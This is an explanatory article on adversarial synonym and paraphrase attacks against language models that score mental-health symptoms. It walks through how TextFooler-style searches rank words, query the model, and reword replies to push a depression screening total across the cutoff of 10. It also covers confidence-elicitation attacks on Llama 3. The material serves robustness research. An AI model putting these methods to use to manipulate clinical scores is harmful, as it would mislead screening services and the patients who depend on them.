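# Paraphrase and synonym attacks on language models that score mental-health symptoms

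## How a language model turns a conversation into symptom scores

A symptom scorer is a language model that reads what a person has said and outputs a number for each symptom of a mental disorder, or a single number for overall severity. Many symptom scorers rate depression, using the scales of questionnaires that clinics already use. The person talks to a chatbot, a virtual interviewer or a clinician instead of filling in the questionnaire, and the model estimates from the transcript how they would have answered it.

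Because the words are the model's only evidence, changing them can change the score. This often happens unintentionally, since people describe the same bad night in many ways. An attacker changes the wording deliberately to move the score while the clinical facts stay the same, either by replacing single words (a synonym attack) or by rewriting whole phrases or messages (a paraphrase attack). Whether either attack succeeds depends on the steps between the transcript and the score.

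### The questionnaires

The PHQ-9 (Patient Health Questionnaire) asks how often nine problems, such as tiredness or trouble sleeping, have bothered a person over the last two weeks. The University of Washington's *Patient Health Questionnaire-9 (PHQ-9)* lists four possible answers: not at all, several days, more than half the days, and nearly every day. These count as 0, 1, 2 and 3, so totals run from 0 to 27. Because the scores measure frequency, someone who sleeps terribly on three nights out of fourteen gets a lower sleep score than someone who sleeps rather badly on twelve.

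The PHQ-8 is the same form without the last question, about thoughts of suicide or self-harm. Researchers use it where interviewers could not adequately help someone who reported such thoughts, according to *Patient Health Questionnaire 8-item depression scale (PHQ-8)*, a page in the documentation for CamCOPS, a software package for psychiatric assessment. PHQ-8 totals range from 0 to 24.

On both forms, the usual screening threshold is a total of 10, and a service flags anyone who scores 10 or more for further assessment. CamCOPS gives this threshold a sensitivity and a specificity of 88%, meaning that it catches 88% of people with major depression and correctly clears 88% of people without it. A one-grade change on one item, such as "several days" of tiredness instead of none, can raise a total from 9 to 10. A change that moves a person across the threshold is a decision flip. It can be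 much smaller than five points, which *Online-delivered 'Teaching Recovery Techniques' for young people with PTSD symptoms* cites as the suggested mark of a clinically significant change on the PHQ-9.

The BDI-II, the second edition of the Beck Depression Inventory, has 21 items, each graded from 0 to 3, for a maximum score of 63. Every item has its own set of statements, four for most items and seven for the ones on sleep and appetite. *Overview of eRisk at CLEF 2025* (Parapar, Perez and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a version in which the sadness item goes from not feeling sad, through sad much of the time and sad all the time, to a sadness the person cannot stand. The lower grades differ in how often the person feels sad, while the top grade describes how intense the sadness is. The self-dislike item moves from lost confidence to disappointment to dislike, with no mention of frequency.

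The PHQ threshold of 10 does not apply to the BDI-II. In *DS@GT ARC at eRisk 2026*, Gong and Guecha (2026) give the conventional BDI-II bands as minimal up to 13, mild from 14, moderate from 20 and severe from 29. Parapar and colleagues instead started the mild band at 10, moderate at 19 and severe at 30.

### One scorer, step by step

eRisk is a yearly competition in which research teams run their systems on the same mental-health tasks. In 2025 its organisers added a pilot task with twelve simulated people, each a ChatGPT persona whose profile three clinical psychologists had helped to design. A profile contained a life history, a way of speaking and up to four main symptoms, along with a rule against self-diagnosis. Teams interviewed each persona, then submitted a BDI-II total, a severity category and up to four main symptoms. No persona has a real questionnaire behind it, so the organisers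 used as the correct answer the total and the symptoms on which three clinicians agreed.

The SINAI group at the University of Jaén in Spain came first of five teams. In *SINAI at eRisk@CLEF 2025*, Marmol-Romero, Garcia-Vega and colleagues (2025) explain that they first used one model for everything, but it failed to balance a coherent conversation with systematic tracking of symptoms. They then divided the work between two copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. An interviewing model talks with the persona, and a scoring model only reads the chat.

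The interviewing model opens with a question about mood and sadness. The persona replies, and the program adds the reply to a log. The scoring model receives the whole log and a prompt that lists the 21 BDI-II symptoms, each with a starting score of 0. It writes its reasoning, then a score for every symptom, then one symptom that needs clarification. The interviewing model asks about that symptom next. When the scoring model writes "None" instead of a symptom, the interview ends and the latest scores become final. The team removed the "None" option from the first round to ensure at least two exchanges, and aimed for no more than 21.

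The scoring prompt replaces the BDI-II's own statements with one scale for all 21 symptoms: 0 for not at all, 1 for mild and not much bother, 2 for very unpleasant but bearable, and 3 for hardly bearable. The prompt also mentions frequency, but the four descriptions are about distress. If a person says that they wake at four most mornings but not how unpleasant it is, the model must infer the distress from tone and word choice, which rewording alters.

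Under another rule in the prompt, the model gives a 0 to any symptom it cannot reliably score. A 0 for sleep can therefore mean either that the person sleeps well or that nobody mentioned sleep. Most of the 21 symptoms never had a question of their own, because SINAI's system sent an average of 6.54 messages per run and each question concerned one named symptom. Gong and Guecha, whose 2026 system borrowed the two-model design, found that these default zeros lower the total score. Their system instead fills in missing scores from related symptoms that the scoring model has graded with confidence, up to a maximum of 2.

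The wording of a reply affects both the grade for the symptom under discussion and, through the loop, which symptom comes up next. If the scoring model treats a vague phrase about tiredness as sufficient, the conversation moves on without the follow-up question that would have established how bad the tiredness is. When Gong and Guecha switched to a cheaper interviewing model with some added rules and kept the same scoring model, one persona's average total dropped from 23.9 to 15.4. The conversations with the cheaper model had stayed on sleep, fatigue and concentration and had not reached the guilt and self-criticism that came up with the other model.

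The caption under the scoring prompt in the SINAI paper describes it as the prompt for the "synonym generation attack stage". However, the figure shows only the instructions for grading 21 symptoms, and Marmol-Romero and colleagues report no attack anywhere in the paper. The phrase is probably left over from another document, and it is not evidence that anyone has attacked this system or that the system would withstand an attack.

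### What the competition results measure

The organisers scored each run in three ways. To calculate closeness of overall level, they subtracted the gap between the estimated and correct totals from 63, divided the result by 63, and averaged over the personas. The severity category rate is the fraction of personas whose estimated total falls in the right band. The symptom hit rate is the share of each persona's main symptoms (up to four) that the system named.

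SINAI's best figures were 0.93 for closeness, 0.66 for category and 0.29 for symptoms, but no single run achieved all three. The team submitted three runs that differed only in how the interviewing model talked: with empathy and a short made-up personal experience, with empathy alone, or with bare questions. The team and the organisers number the first two styles in opposite order, so it is unclear which of the two produced which row below. The table also includes three runs from the 2026 edition, which had twenty new personas. The column of average points off shows closeness converted back into BDI-II points.

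| Run | Closeness | Average points off, out of 63 | Right category | Main symptoms named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SINAI 2025, best on closeness | 0.93 | 4.4 | 0.58 | 0.29 |
| SINAI 2025, best on category | 0.92 | 5.0 | 0.66 | 0.21 |
| SINAI 2025, bare questions | 0.88 | 7.6 | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| pjmathematician 2026 (winner) | 0.93 | 4.7 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| DS@GT 2026 | 0.91 | 5.9 | 0.55 | 0.19 |
| SINAI 2026 | 0.90 | 6.4 | 0.47 | 0.17 |

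Closeness can be high even when the errors are large. A system that is ten points off every time, enough to skip a whole band, still gets 0.84. The category rate is stricter, and 0.66 means that eight of the twelve personas were categorized correctly. Picking four of the 21 symptoms at random would find 19% of a persona's main symptoms on average, so the symptom figure of 0.29 is a modest gain over chance, and the last two rows of the table show no gain.

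The organisers did not check item grades, so 0.29 is not the share of the 21 items that the system graded correctly. A system can still produce a good total alongside a poor list of symptoms, because a grade that is too high offsets one that is too low. Suppose a person's correct grades are 3 for sleep, 3 for fatigue, 0 for concentration and 0 for irritability. A scorer that outputs 1, 2, 2 and 1 gets every item wrong but the total of 6 exactly right. These offsetting errors do not protect the total against rewording. If a new phrase about sleep lowers a grade that is already too low, the grades that are too high will not necessarily rise to compensate.

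### Three ways to get a number out

SINAI's scoring model writes its grades as text, and a program extracts them. This is the most common method for chat models, and it needs no training data. The model gives only whole grades, and occasionally it gives no usable grade because it breaks the format or runs out of space before it answers.

A program can also use the probabilities that a language model assigns to every candidate for its next piece of text, including the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3. The program can take the most likely digit, or it can compute an expected value by multiplying each grade by its probability and adding the results. Suppose that for one description of poor sleep the probabilities of 0 to 3 are 0.05, 0.48, 0.42 and 0.05. The most likely grade is 1 and the expected value is 1.47. If a slightly different description changes the middle two probabilities to 0.42 and 0.48, this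 small change raises the most likely grade to 2, but the expected value only to 1.53. A rewording can also shift the probabilities a good deal without changing the most likely digit, and a test that records only written grades would miss that shift.

The remaining option is a regression output. Researchers train a formula or a small extra layer on interviews with known questionnaire scores, and the result can be any number, such as 9.7. The layer can take the model's internal representation of the text directly as input. Lee, Han and Woo (2026), in *Interpretable depression assessment using a large language model*, combined written ratings with regression. Their model first writes ratings from 0 to 10 on 23 questions about symptoms, style of language and distorted thinking, and a linear regression then turns the ratings into a PHQ-8 total. For sleep, the model rates how much the participant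 "expresses" trouble sleeping, whereas the PHQ-8 measures how often the trouble occurs. Two people with equally bad sleep could express it with very different force, so this design may be more sensitive to wording than the PHQ-8, though Lee and colleagues did not test that.

A rater configuration consists of the model, the instruction, the answer format and the scoring rule. Changing any one of them can change the score for the same transcript, so accuracy and robustness figures apply to a specific configuration rather than to the model alone.

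In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Depression Symptom Estimation*, Merzougui, Dias and colleagues compared having a language model write the score with training an output layer to predict it. They used DAIC-WOZ, a set of interviews between volunteers and a virtual interviewer. Llama 3.1 8B's written answers missed the PHQ-8 total by an average of 4.02 points when it answered directly and 2.89 when it first reasoned step by step. With a trained output layer, the average error was 4.55 points, or 4.30 when the training also adjusted the model itself. The training set had only 107 interviews, so a larger one might reverse the ranking. In the same experiment, average error was a poor guide to how well a model sorted people above and below the threshold of 10. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had a larger average error than the best Llama version, 3.47 points against 2.89, but a much better F1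 score, 0.84 against 0.64. F1 combines missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. Only 14 of the 47 test interviews were above the threshold, so a few people near it can change the F1 score a lot.

### Accuracy on recorded interviews

On 46 test interviews from the same collection, the regression by Lee and colleagues was off by an average of 2.91 PHQ-8 points, and on 86 interviews from a later collection it was off by 2.86. Asking the model directly for the severity score gave average errors of 3.51 and 3.87. When Lee and colleagues had the model rewrite its instruction and ran everything again, the regression's errors rose to 3.22 and 3.31. Three points is a small part of the 24-point scale, but an error of that size can move someone whose correct total is between 7 and 12 across the usual depression cutoff of 10.

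*LLAMADRS*, a benchmark by Kebe, Girard and colleagues (current version April 2026), contains 541 interviews with 277 psychiatric inpatients. Trained raters scored the interviews on the Montgomery–Åsberg Depression Rating Scale, which has ten items graded 0 to 6. The team ran 25 open models in two ways. In one, the model read the whole interview and gave a total score. In the other, it graded each item separately from the relevant passage, and a program added up the grades.

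Adding up items worked better for every model. The error of Qwen 2.5 72B, a mid-sized model from Alibaba, fell from 5.53 points to 3.80, and that of OpenAI's open model GPT OSS 120B fell from 6.80 to 3.78. Some of the larger improvements partly reflect unusable answers, which Kebe and colleagues counted as the maximum possible error. Long transcripts made these answers more common in models that reason at length. Kebe and colleagues treat an error below 6 points as clinically acceptable, and most models met that threshold when a program added up the items.

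In these results, Qwen 2.5 72B's item scores were off by 0.74 points on average. If all its errors for a patient had been in the same direction, its total scores would have been off by 7.4 points. They were off by 3.80, so about half of the item error cancelled out. Reduced appetite was the easiest item for most of the strong models, with an average error of 0.4 to 0.5 points, while the error for reduced sleep was closer to 0.9. Apparent sadness was among the hardest items because a rater judges it partly from face and posture, which a transcript doesn't show.

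Llama 3.1 8B, the model inside SINAI's system, did poorly. Its item errors averaged 1.30 points, with 1.61 on sleep and 1.57 on lassitude, and its summed total was off by 8.30 points. This does not directly refute the 4.4-point figure from eRisk, because the two settings differ in scale, prompt and reference scores. But the eRisk personas were written to show their main symptoms repeatedly and coherently, which inpatients may not do, so the figure from real interviews is the better guide to how a model of this size would perform in a clinic.

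How much the interview covers may matter as much as the model. In *Using Large Language Models to Measure Symptom Severity in Patients At Risk* (Chen, Horga and Escola, 2025), OpenAI's o3-mini scored 24 psychiatric symptoms, each from 1 to 7, for people at high risk of schizophrenia. On semi-structured interviews, 84% of the model's scores for the median symptom were within one point of the clinician's, about the same agreement as an older study had found between two human raters. On free-form interviews, the model's average total was 28, roughly ten points below the clinicians' and close to the scale's minimum of 24. Anxiety, depression and guilt were among the symptoms it underrated most. Chen and colleagues attribute the low scores to information the patients had no occasion to give.

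## How a rewording attack works, and how often it keeps the meaning

In a rewording attack, the attacker tries different wordings of what a person said, sends each one to the scorer and keeps those that change the score. The new wording must preserve the clinical facts. A program can easily check whether the score changed, but it is much harder to establish whether the facts are still the same. Researchers who re-examined the best-known attacks found that most of the rewordings had changed the meaning.

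### The definition

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack as a goal, such as a wrong label, plus a set of constraints, such as keeping the meaning and the grammar. The altered text has to achieve the goal and satisfy every constraint.

Let x be the original text, S(x) the total symptom score the model gives it, and M(x) the set of all rewordings of x that keep its meaning. An attacker searches M(x) for the text x′ that maximises S(x) − S(x′) to lower the total, or S(x′) − S(x) to raise it.

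The attacker may care only about the screening decision. On the PHQ-8, the goal is then an x′ with S(x′) below 10 when S(x) is 10 or more, or the reverse. The difficulty depends on the original total, since a 10 has to fall by one point and a 17 by eight. An attack can also target a single item, such as sleep, and can succeed without changing the total if the rewording moves another item's score by the same amount in the opposite direction.

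Raising and lowering a score may not be equally easy. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, attacked fake-news detectors and found it easy to make a real article look fake but much harder to make a fake one look real. A test that only tries to raise scores, or only tries to lower them, can therefore miss a weakness.

Nobody can list M(x) in full, so attack programs search an approximation of it. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) gives a typical one, built from word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place words with similar uses close together. The program finds the k nearest neighbours of each word in the text, and the search set contains every text made by keeping each word or swapping it for one of its neighbours. With five neighbours per word, a ten-word sentence has about 60 million versions. Many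 of them differ in meaning from the original, and all of them keep its word order and structure.

Some tests of language models as raters resemble rewording attacks but change the content of the text. In *YESciEval*, D'Souza, Babaei Giglou and Münch (2025) had four open models grade answers to science questions from 1 to 5, then damaged the answers, for instance by adding a sentence about an Olympic basketball final. The models proved fragile, in that their grades stayed high when they should have fallen. A rewording attack is meant to keep the meaning, so the model is at fault if its grade changes.

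### A worked example

Suppose a scorer computes an expected value for each PHQ-8 item, and an invented person gets 1.6 for loss of interest, 1.7 for low mood, 1.4 for sleep, 1.5 for fatigue, 1.0 for appetite, 1.3 for self-criticism, 1.1 for concentration and 0.7 for slowness or restlessness. The total is 10.3, which is above the cutoff of 10, so the screen is positive. The person then describes the same sleep and tiredness in different words. The sleep value falls from 1.4 to 1.1 and fatigue from 1.5 to 1.3, while the other values stay the same. This lowers the total to 9.8 and makes the screen negative.

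Neither item's score changed by as much as a third of a point, but the decision flipped because the total was already close to 10. If the program had rounded the total before comparing it with the threshold, 10.3 and 9.8 would both have become 10 and the person would have stayed flagged.

A scorer that takes the most likely grade for each item behaves in yet another way. The table gives invented probabilities that produce the expected values above. For fatigue, it shows two possible starting points, A and B, with the same expected value.

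| Item and wording | Grade 0 | Grade 1 | Grade 2 | Grade 3 | Expected value | Most likely grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep, original | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1.4 | 1 |
| Sleep, reworded | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 1.1 | 1 |
| Fatigue, original (A) | 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.11 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Fatigue, original (B) | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.12 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Fatigue, reworded | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 1.3 | 1 |

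Suppose the most likely grades for the other six items add up to 7. Sleep adds 1 both before and after the rewording, even though its expected value moved more than fatigue's. With starting point A, fatigue also stays at 1, so the total is 9 both times and the scorer doesn't flag the person under either wording. With starting point B, fatigue falls from 2 to 1 and the total falls from 10 to 9, so the scorer stops flagging the person, which is a decision flip.

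### What the attacker can see

An attacker needs some signal that a rewording is working. *Confidence Elicitation* (Formento, Foo and Ng, 2025) distinguishes three levels of access to the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its gradients, which show how the output responds to small changes in each part of the input. In a grey-box attack, the attacker sees some internal information, such as the probability of each possible answer. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the final answer. Jin and colleagues call their attack black-box because the model's design and parameters are hidden, but it uses the model's confidence scores, which makes it grey-box by this definition.

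*Breaking BERT* (Subedi, Shah and colleagues, 2025) describes a white-box attack on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018 and that many researchers have trained further to classify texts. Subedi and colleagues took a BERT model that classified tweets as positive or negative, used its gradients to find the words that mattered most to the classification, and replaced them.

Formento and colleagues regard access to probabilities as unrealistic for commercial models, many of which return only text. A symptom scorer still reveals more than most classifiers because its final answer is a number. If a service displays a PHQ-8 total, an attacker can see that one version of a sentence scored 12 and another 11, then keep rewording the second. Most rewordings produce no visible change if the service displays only "further assessment recommended". A person who talks to the scorer once and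 never sees a result can't compare rewordings this way, and would have to test them on another model.

### How TextFooler searches

The best-known synonym attack is TextFooler, which Jin and colleagues published in 2019. It first ranks the words of a text by importance. To score each word, it deletes the word, runs the target model on the remaining text, and records how far the model's confidence in the original label drops. If the deletion changes the label, the program adds the new label's gain in confidence to the score. It then sets aside very common words such as "the", "when" and "none", because replacing them tends to break the grammar.

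The program then works down the ranking. For each word, it collects up to 50 nearby words from an embedding space that other researchers had adjusted to move synonyms closer together and opposites further apart. It discards candidates that are a different part of speech from the original word, then puts each remaining candidate into the sentence. A second model turns the old and new sentences into lists of numbers so the program can compare them, and the program discards any candidate whose sentence falls below a similarity threshold.

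If any remaining candidate changes the label, TextFooler picks the one with the highest sentence similarity and stops. Otherwise it keeps the candidate that lowers the model's confidence most and moves to the next word. On a symptom scorer, a word's importance would be how much the score changes when the word is removed, and the search would end when the total crossed the threshold.

In a clinical statement such as "I have been tired most days", a good scorer depends heavily on "tired" and "most" because they give the symptom and its frequency. This ranking would put both words near the top, so the search would begin with the words whose replacement is most likely to change the meaning.

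Jin and colleagues tested TextFooler on several models, of which BERT was the strongest. On film reviews averaging 215 words, BERT's accuracy fell from 90.9% to 13.6% after TextFooler changed 6.1% of the words. Its accuracy fell from 97.0% to 6.6% on Yelp reviews and from 94.2% to 12.5% on sorting news by topic, though TextFooler had to change 22% of the words in the news items. The attack queried the model an average of 1,134 times per film review.

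They also ran a control to separate the effect of the attack from that of ordinary variation in wording. The program replaced the same share of words but chose them at random instead of by importance. On single-sentence film reviews, BERT's accuracy fell from 86.0% to 68.3%, compared with 11.5% under the full attack. On news topics, it stayed at 80.8%, compared with 12.5% under the full attack. The program still picked the most damaging replacement for each word, so a rewording that wasn't chosen to fool the model would probably have an even smaller effect.

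When Jin and colleagues altered film reviews so that one model misclassified them, another model still classified 75% to 90% of them correctly. With shorter texts, in a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the second model classified 49% to 68% correctly. An attacker who can practise only on a substitute model would therefore lose much of the effect, at least with long texts and models this different from each other.

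Other synonym attacks follow the same general plan but find candidate words differently. PWWS takes them from WordNet, a large database that groups English words by meaning. BERT-Attack blanks out a word and uses BERT to generate 48 words that fit the gap. A word can fit the gap and still reverse the meaning, as when "well" replaces "badly" in "I slept badly."

### Rewriting whole sentences

Morris and colleagues describe synonym replacement as an easy way to produce a subset of all paraphrases. A paraphrase attack searches more of them, including versions that reorder clauses, turn a noun into a verb or merge two sentences. The program can't find all of these by replacing one word at a time, so it needs a second language model to write them.

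Kassem and Saad (2024), in *Finding a Needle in the Adversarial Haystack*, trained a model in two stages to write adversarial paraphrases. They first taught FLAN-T5, a Google model, to paraphrase. The 96,073 sentence pairs they used came from a pool of 560,550, from which they had removed pairs that shared too many words or too much word order. They then trained the model further by reinforcement learning, in which a program scores each output and adjusts the model towards higher scores. Half of the score rewarded lowering the target classifier's confidence in the correct label, and half rewarded keeping the meaning. A penalty limited how far the model drifted from its original way of writing.

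After the paraphraser was trained against a particular target, the five target classifiers labelled only 35% to 42% of its paraphrases correctly, compared with 63% to 90% without that training. The comparison is rough because the untargeted paraphrases failed the team's quality filter on some datasets, but it agrees with the random-word control in the TextFooler experiments. In both cases, choosing a rewording for its effect on the classifier lowered accuracy far more than rewording alone.

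This distinction matters when reading newer results, because many tests called synonym or paraphrase attacks involve no such choice. *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems* (2026) uses both kinds as baselines. For synonym substitution, a program samples words at a rate of 10% and replaces them with WordNet synonyms of the same part of speech. For paraphrase, a language model is instructed to restate the claim neutrally. Neither procedure uses the target model to choose the wording, so both come closer to testing natural rewording. The same holds for *Role-Aware Artificial Intelligence Across Augmentation and Automation in Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2026), in which random paraphrasing lowered a text classifier's accuracy more than random synonym swaps did, perhaps only because a paraphrase changes more of the text.

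### Results on large language models

Symptom scorers usually run on models that are far larger than BERT and follow written instructions. Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert (2025), in *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms*, attacked one 2024 model, Meta's Llama 3, along with five older models. Llama 3 classified 92% of the original film reviews correctly. The attack succeeded on 97% to 100% of those reviews, depending on how the program chose the words to replace. It changed between 7% and 11% of the words and sent 415 to 581 queries for each success. On the same reviews, the attack succeeded only about 70% of the time against DeBERTa, an older and smaller model, so newer and larger models are not necessarily safer.

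The attack had access to the model's probabilities and placed few limits on the replacements. The program tried WordNet synonyms for each chosen word until the label changed. Belde and colleagues then used sentence embeddings to compare the new review with the old one, and reported an average similarity of 90 to 92 out of 100 for Llama 3. Evidence on older attacks, covered in later sections, shows that a score in that range is little evidence that any particular fact survived.

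The number of queries would be a greater obstacle with interviews than with reviews. Ranking words by deletion takes one query per word, so a 5,000-word transcript needs 5,000 queries before the first replacement. One method that Belde and colleagues tested first deletes whole sentences to find the one that matters most, then examines the words in that sentence. On Llama 3 this saved no queries with 215-word reviews, but it should save more as texts get longer. In an interview, it would quickly find the few replies about sleep or tiredness.

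Formento and colleagues showed that an attack can work without access to the model's probabilities. They attacked Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B by asking each model to rate its own confidence. On two of their three datasets, the model guessed the label 20 times and rated its confidence in each guess from "Highest" to "Lowest". The program converted these ratings to points from 5 to 1 and combined them into an estimated probability for the current label. It then tried synonyms for up to five randomly chosen words, keeping a replacement whenever the estimate fell. This attack succeeded more often than the best earlier method that used only final answers, with fewer queries and smaller changes in measured similarity.

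*On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) describes the closest published method to an attack on a symptom score. It targets the confidence that a language model states in its own answer. In one version, modeled on TextFooler, a program deletes words one at a time, measures how far the stated confidence drops, and ranks the words by that drop before looking for synonyms. The same procedure could target a symptom total, because it doesn't depend on the number being a confidence. But unlike a stated confidence, a sleep grade has an external correct value for a given text, so an attack on symptom scores has to preserve the text's meaning more strictly.

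Research in 2026 has moved towards attackers that learn. *RL-ATTACK* (2026) uses reinforcement learning, and criticises TextFooler and BERT-Attack for drawing candidate replacements from outside resources that aren't tuned to the target model's weaknesses. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reviews the wider field and cites a 2025 experiment by Mamta and Cocarascu in which large language models were still vulnerable to word and character changes that preserved meaning. This work supports the view that an attacker could change a symptom score by changing words, but none of it involves symptom scores. The models attacked directly here are also small and much weaker than the strongest models of 2026.

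### Whether the rewordings keep the meaning

Jin and colleagues asked people to check TextFooler's output. On 100 altered film-review sentences, the judges gave the original and the altered text the same label 92% of the time. They also rated each pair as similar (1), ambiguous (0.5) or dissimilar (0), and the average was 0.91. *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2020) reports a similar result for another synonym attack, with people's accuracy in classifying film reviews only 2% lower for the altered versions than for the originals.

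Morris and colleagues suspected that asking people whether two passages are similar was too easy a test, since passages that differ by a few words look similar whatever those words are. They instead asked people whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler averaged 3.28 and an earlier attack averaged 2.70, both below the minimum of 4 that they proposed. One successful TextFooler attack changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

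They then tightened TextFooler's filters until people agreed, on average, that the rewording kept the meaning. They raised the minimum similarity to 0.90 for words and 0.98 for sentences, and required each change to pass a grammar checker. The table gives the results for BERT.

| Texts | Attack success, original filters | Attack success, strict filters | Meaning rating, original filters | Meaning rating, strict filters |
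|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, full length | 85.0% | 13.9% | 3.41 | 4.06 |
| Yelp reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% | 3.05 | 3.94 |
| Film reviews, one sentence | 86.6% | 10.6% | 3.37 | 4.18 |

So most, but not all, of the original success came from changing the meaning. In one surviving example, BERT's classification of "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" changed from negative to positive when "film" became "films". A weakness affecting 5% to 14% of texts would still be serious for a service that screens thousands of people.

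In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) asked people to judge single replacements instead of whole texts. They showed people 100 replacements from each of four attacks, with a few words of context, and asked whether each change preserved the meaning. TextFooler did best, but only 24% of its replacements scored above "somewhat agree", compared with 7% for BERT-Attack.

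An attack usually replaces several words, and Hauser and colleagues count it as valid only if every replacement is acceptable. If each replacement has a 24% chance of being acceptable, the chance that all of them are is about 6% for two replacements and just over 1% for three. Averaging over the number of words each attack changed, they estimate that 96% to 99% of successful attacks fail to preserve the meaning. The calculation wrongly assumes that replacements are independent, but Hauser and colleagues expect that this makes the share of attacks that preserve the meaning look too high, not too low.

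This estimate should not carry over directly to symptom scores. Turning a positive film review into a negative one usually takes several changes, because the whole review points one way. Moving a PHQ-8 total of 10 below the cutoff may take only one. If so, the relevant figure is closer to 24% than to 4%, and an attacker can also read the results and discard any that change the meaning.

Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, checked 26,600 replacements that PWWS had made in news stories against the WordNet entries for the original words. Only 20.2% were synonyms in the sense the sentence required. Another 75.4% were synonyms of the original word in a different sense, as when "I highly recommend it" becomes "I highly urge it". TextFooler draws its candidates from a word's nearest neighbours in an embedding space, and these were worse.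 Among the 30 nearest, an average of 0.22 were synonyms in the right sense, about one was a synonym in a wrong sense, and some 27 had no listed relation to the word.

The filters did not fix this. In Chiang and Lee's tests, word similarity scored 0.627 at separating right-sense synonyms from wrong-sense ones, on a measure where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Sentence similarity was no better, since replacing words with their opposites lowered it about as much as replacing them with true synonyms. Even swapping in random common words left it at roughly 0.80 or above, and many attacks accept anything over about 0.85. Chiang and Lee judged replacements against a dictionary rather than with human readers, so some of those they reject may be acceptable in context. Hauser and colleagues used human readers and reached much the same conclusion.

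Chiang and Lee also found a flaw in the stricter version of TextFooler. Many of its surviving changes only alter a verb's ending, which the grammar checker often misses. When they put an average of 4.37 wrong verb forms into each sentence, the checker reported 0.97 errors. Such changes might disqualify an attack on essays. But wrong verb endings are normal in transcribed speech and in second-language writing, so it would be a defect if they changed a symptom score.

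*Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which 43 crowdworkers tried to fool a sentiment classifier by replacing single words in film reviews while keeping the meaning and grammar. The workers saw the classifier's verdict after every change, and coloured highlighting showed which words mattered most. They succeeded with 48.8% of the 170 reviews. Other people then rated the altered reviews, and only 58% of those that had fooled the classifier still had their original sentiment. The workers therefore fooled the classifier without changing the sentiment in just over a quarter of the reviews.

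TextFooler fooled the same classifier on 99.4% of the reviews, and 93% of its successes kept their sentiment. The workers needed an average of 10.9 queries for each valid success, compared with 515 for TextFooler. The workers' count excludes the queries used to produce the highlighting. Someone retyping a message to a chatbot that displays a score could make eleven tries, but would also need some idea of which words matter.

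The 93% differs from the low ratings in Morris and in Hauser because people had to judge different things. In one review from the experiment by Mozes and colleagues, TextFooler replaced "dullest" with "neatest" in a sentence about one of the dullest films the reviewer had ever seen. The rest of the review was so hostile that readers still gave it the lowest possible sentiment rating, even though the sentence's meaning had changed. The stricter studies are a better guide for symptom scoring, because a symptom scorer depends on particular facts, such as the number of bad nights, and a single wrong word can change one of those facts without altering the general impression that someone is unwell.

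### When a changed word should change the score

Even a good synonym can alter what a questionnaire measures. For example, a person who says they have felt tired every day for two weeks scores 3 ("nearly every day") for that symptom on the PHQ-8. If "every day" becomes "often", the sentence could fit a score of 1, 2 or 3, so a scorer that lowers its grade has read it correctly. Replacing "for two weeks" with "lately" similarly removes the evidence about how long the tiredness has lasted.

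Replacing "tired" with "exhausted" makes the feeling stronger without changing its frequency. SINAI's eRisk system prompts the model to score how hard each symptom is to bear, so "exhausted" should get a higher grade there. The PHQ-8 item measures only frequency, so the grade should not change if the sentence already states the frequency. If the person has not said how often, a rater might reasonably take the stronger word as weak evidence of a more persistent problem. Whether a swap belongs in M(x) therefore depends on the questionnaire and on what else the person has said.

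Jin and colleagues ran into the same difficulty outside medicine. Replacing "kid" with "girl" is harmless in a film review, but it changes the correct answer when the task is to decide whether "a girl is running" follows from "a kid with red hat is running". Morris and colleagues add that swapping "why" for "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct answer when a program has to classify a passage as modern or early modern English. Some symptom scorers also use style. The regression by Lee, Han and Woo, for example, takes ratings of a person's style of language as part of its input. A new style may legitimately change those ratings, but it doesn't change the person's PHQ-8 answers, so a large shift in the predicted total would still be an error.

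*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) defines an altered text as valid if human readers give it the same label as the original. To apply this standard to a symptom scorer, researchers could have clinicians grade each item from the original and from the rewording, without knowing which is which, and accept the pair only if the grades match. This would catch a change from "every day" to "often", which readers could easily miss if asked only whether the texts are similar. But clinician grading is slow and expensive, so researchers need an automatic check to filter the candidates first.

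### Entailment in both directions

One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "I was tired every day" entails "I was often tired", but not the other way round, because someone who is often tired can still have good days. If each sentence entails the other, they state the same facts. This test, called bidirectional entailment, is stricter than embedding similarity, which measures how close two sentences are in topic and vocabulary and gives the same score whichever sentence comes first. Kassem and Saad give the example of "I bought an iPad" and "I bought a Laptop", which one common similarity measure scores highly although they describe different purchases.

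To automate the test, Kassem and Saad used a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Their mutual entailment score is the average of the model's probability that sentence A entails sentence B and its probability that B entails A. Mutual entailment and embedding similarity can also disagree in the other direction. Their trained paraphrases averaged about 90% on mutual entailment but only 71% to 74% on embedding similarity, because a thorough paraphrase uses different words for the same facts. A strict similarity filter would throw out many of the rewordings that are most useful for testing robustness.

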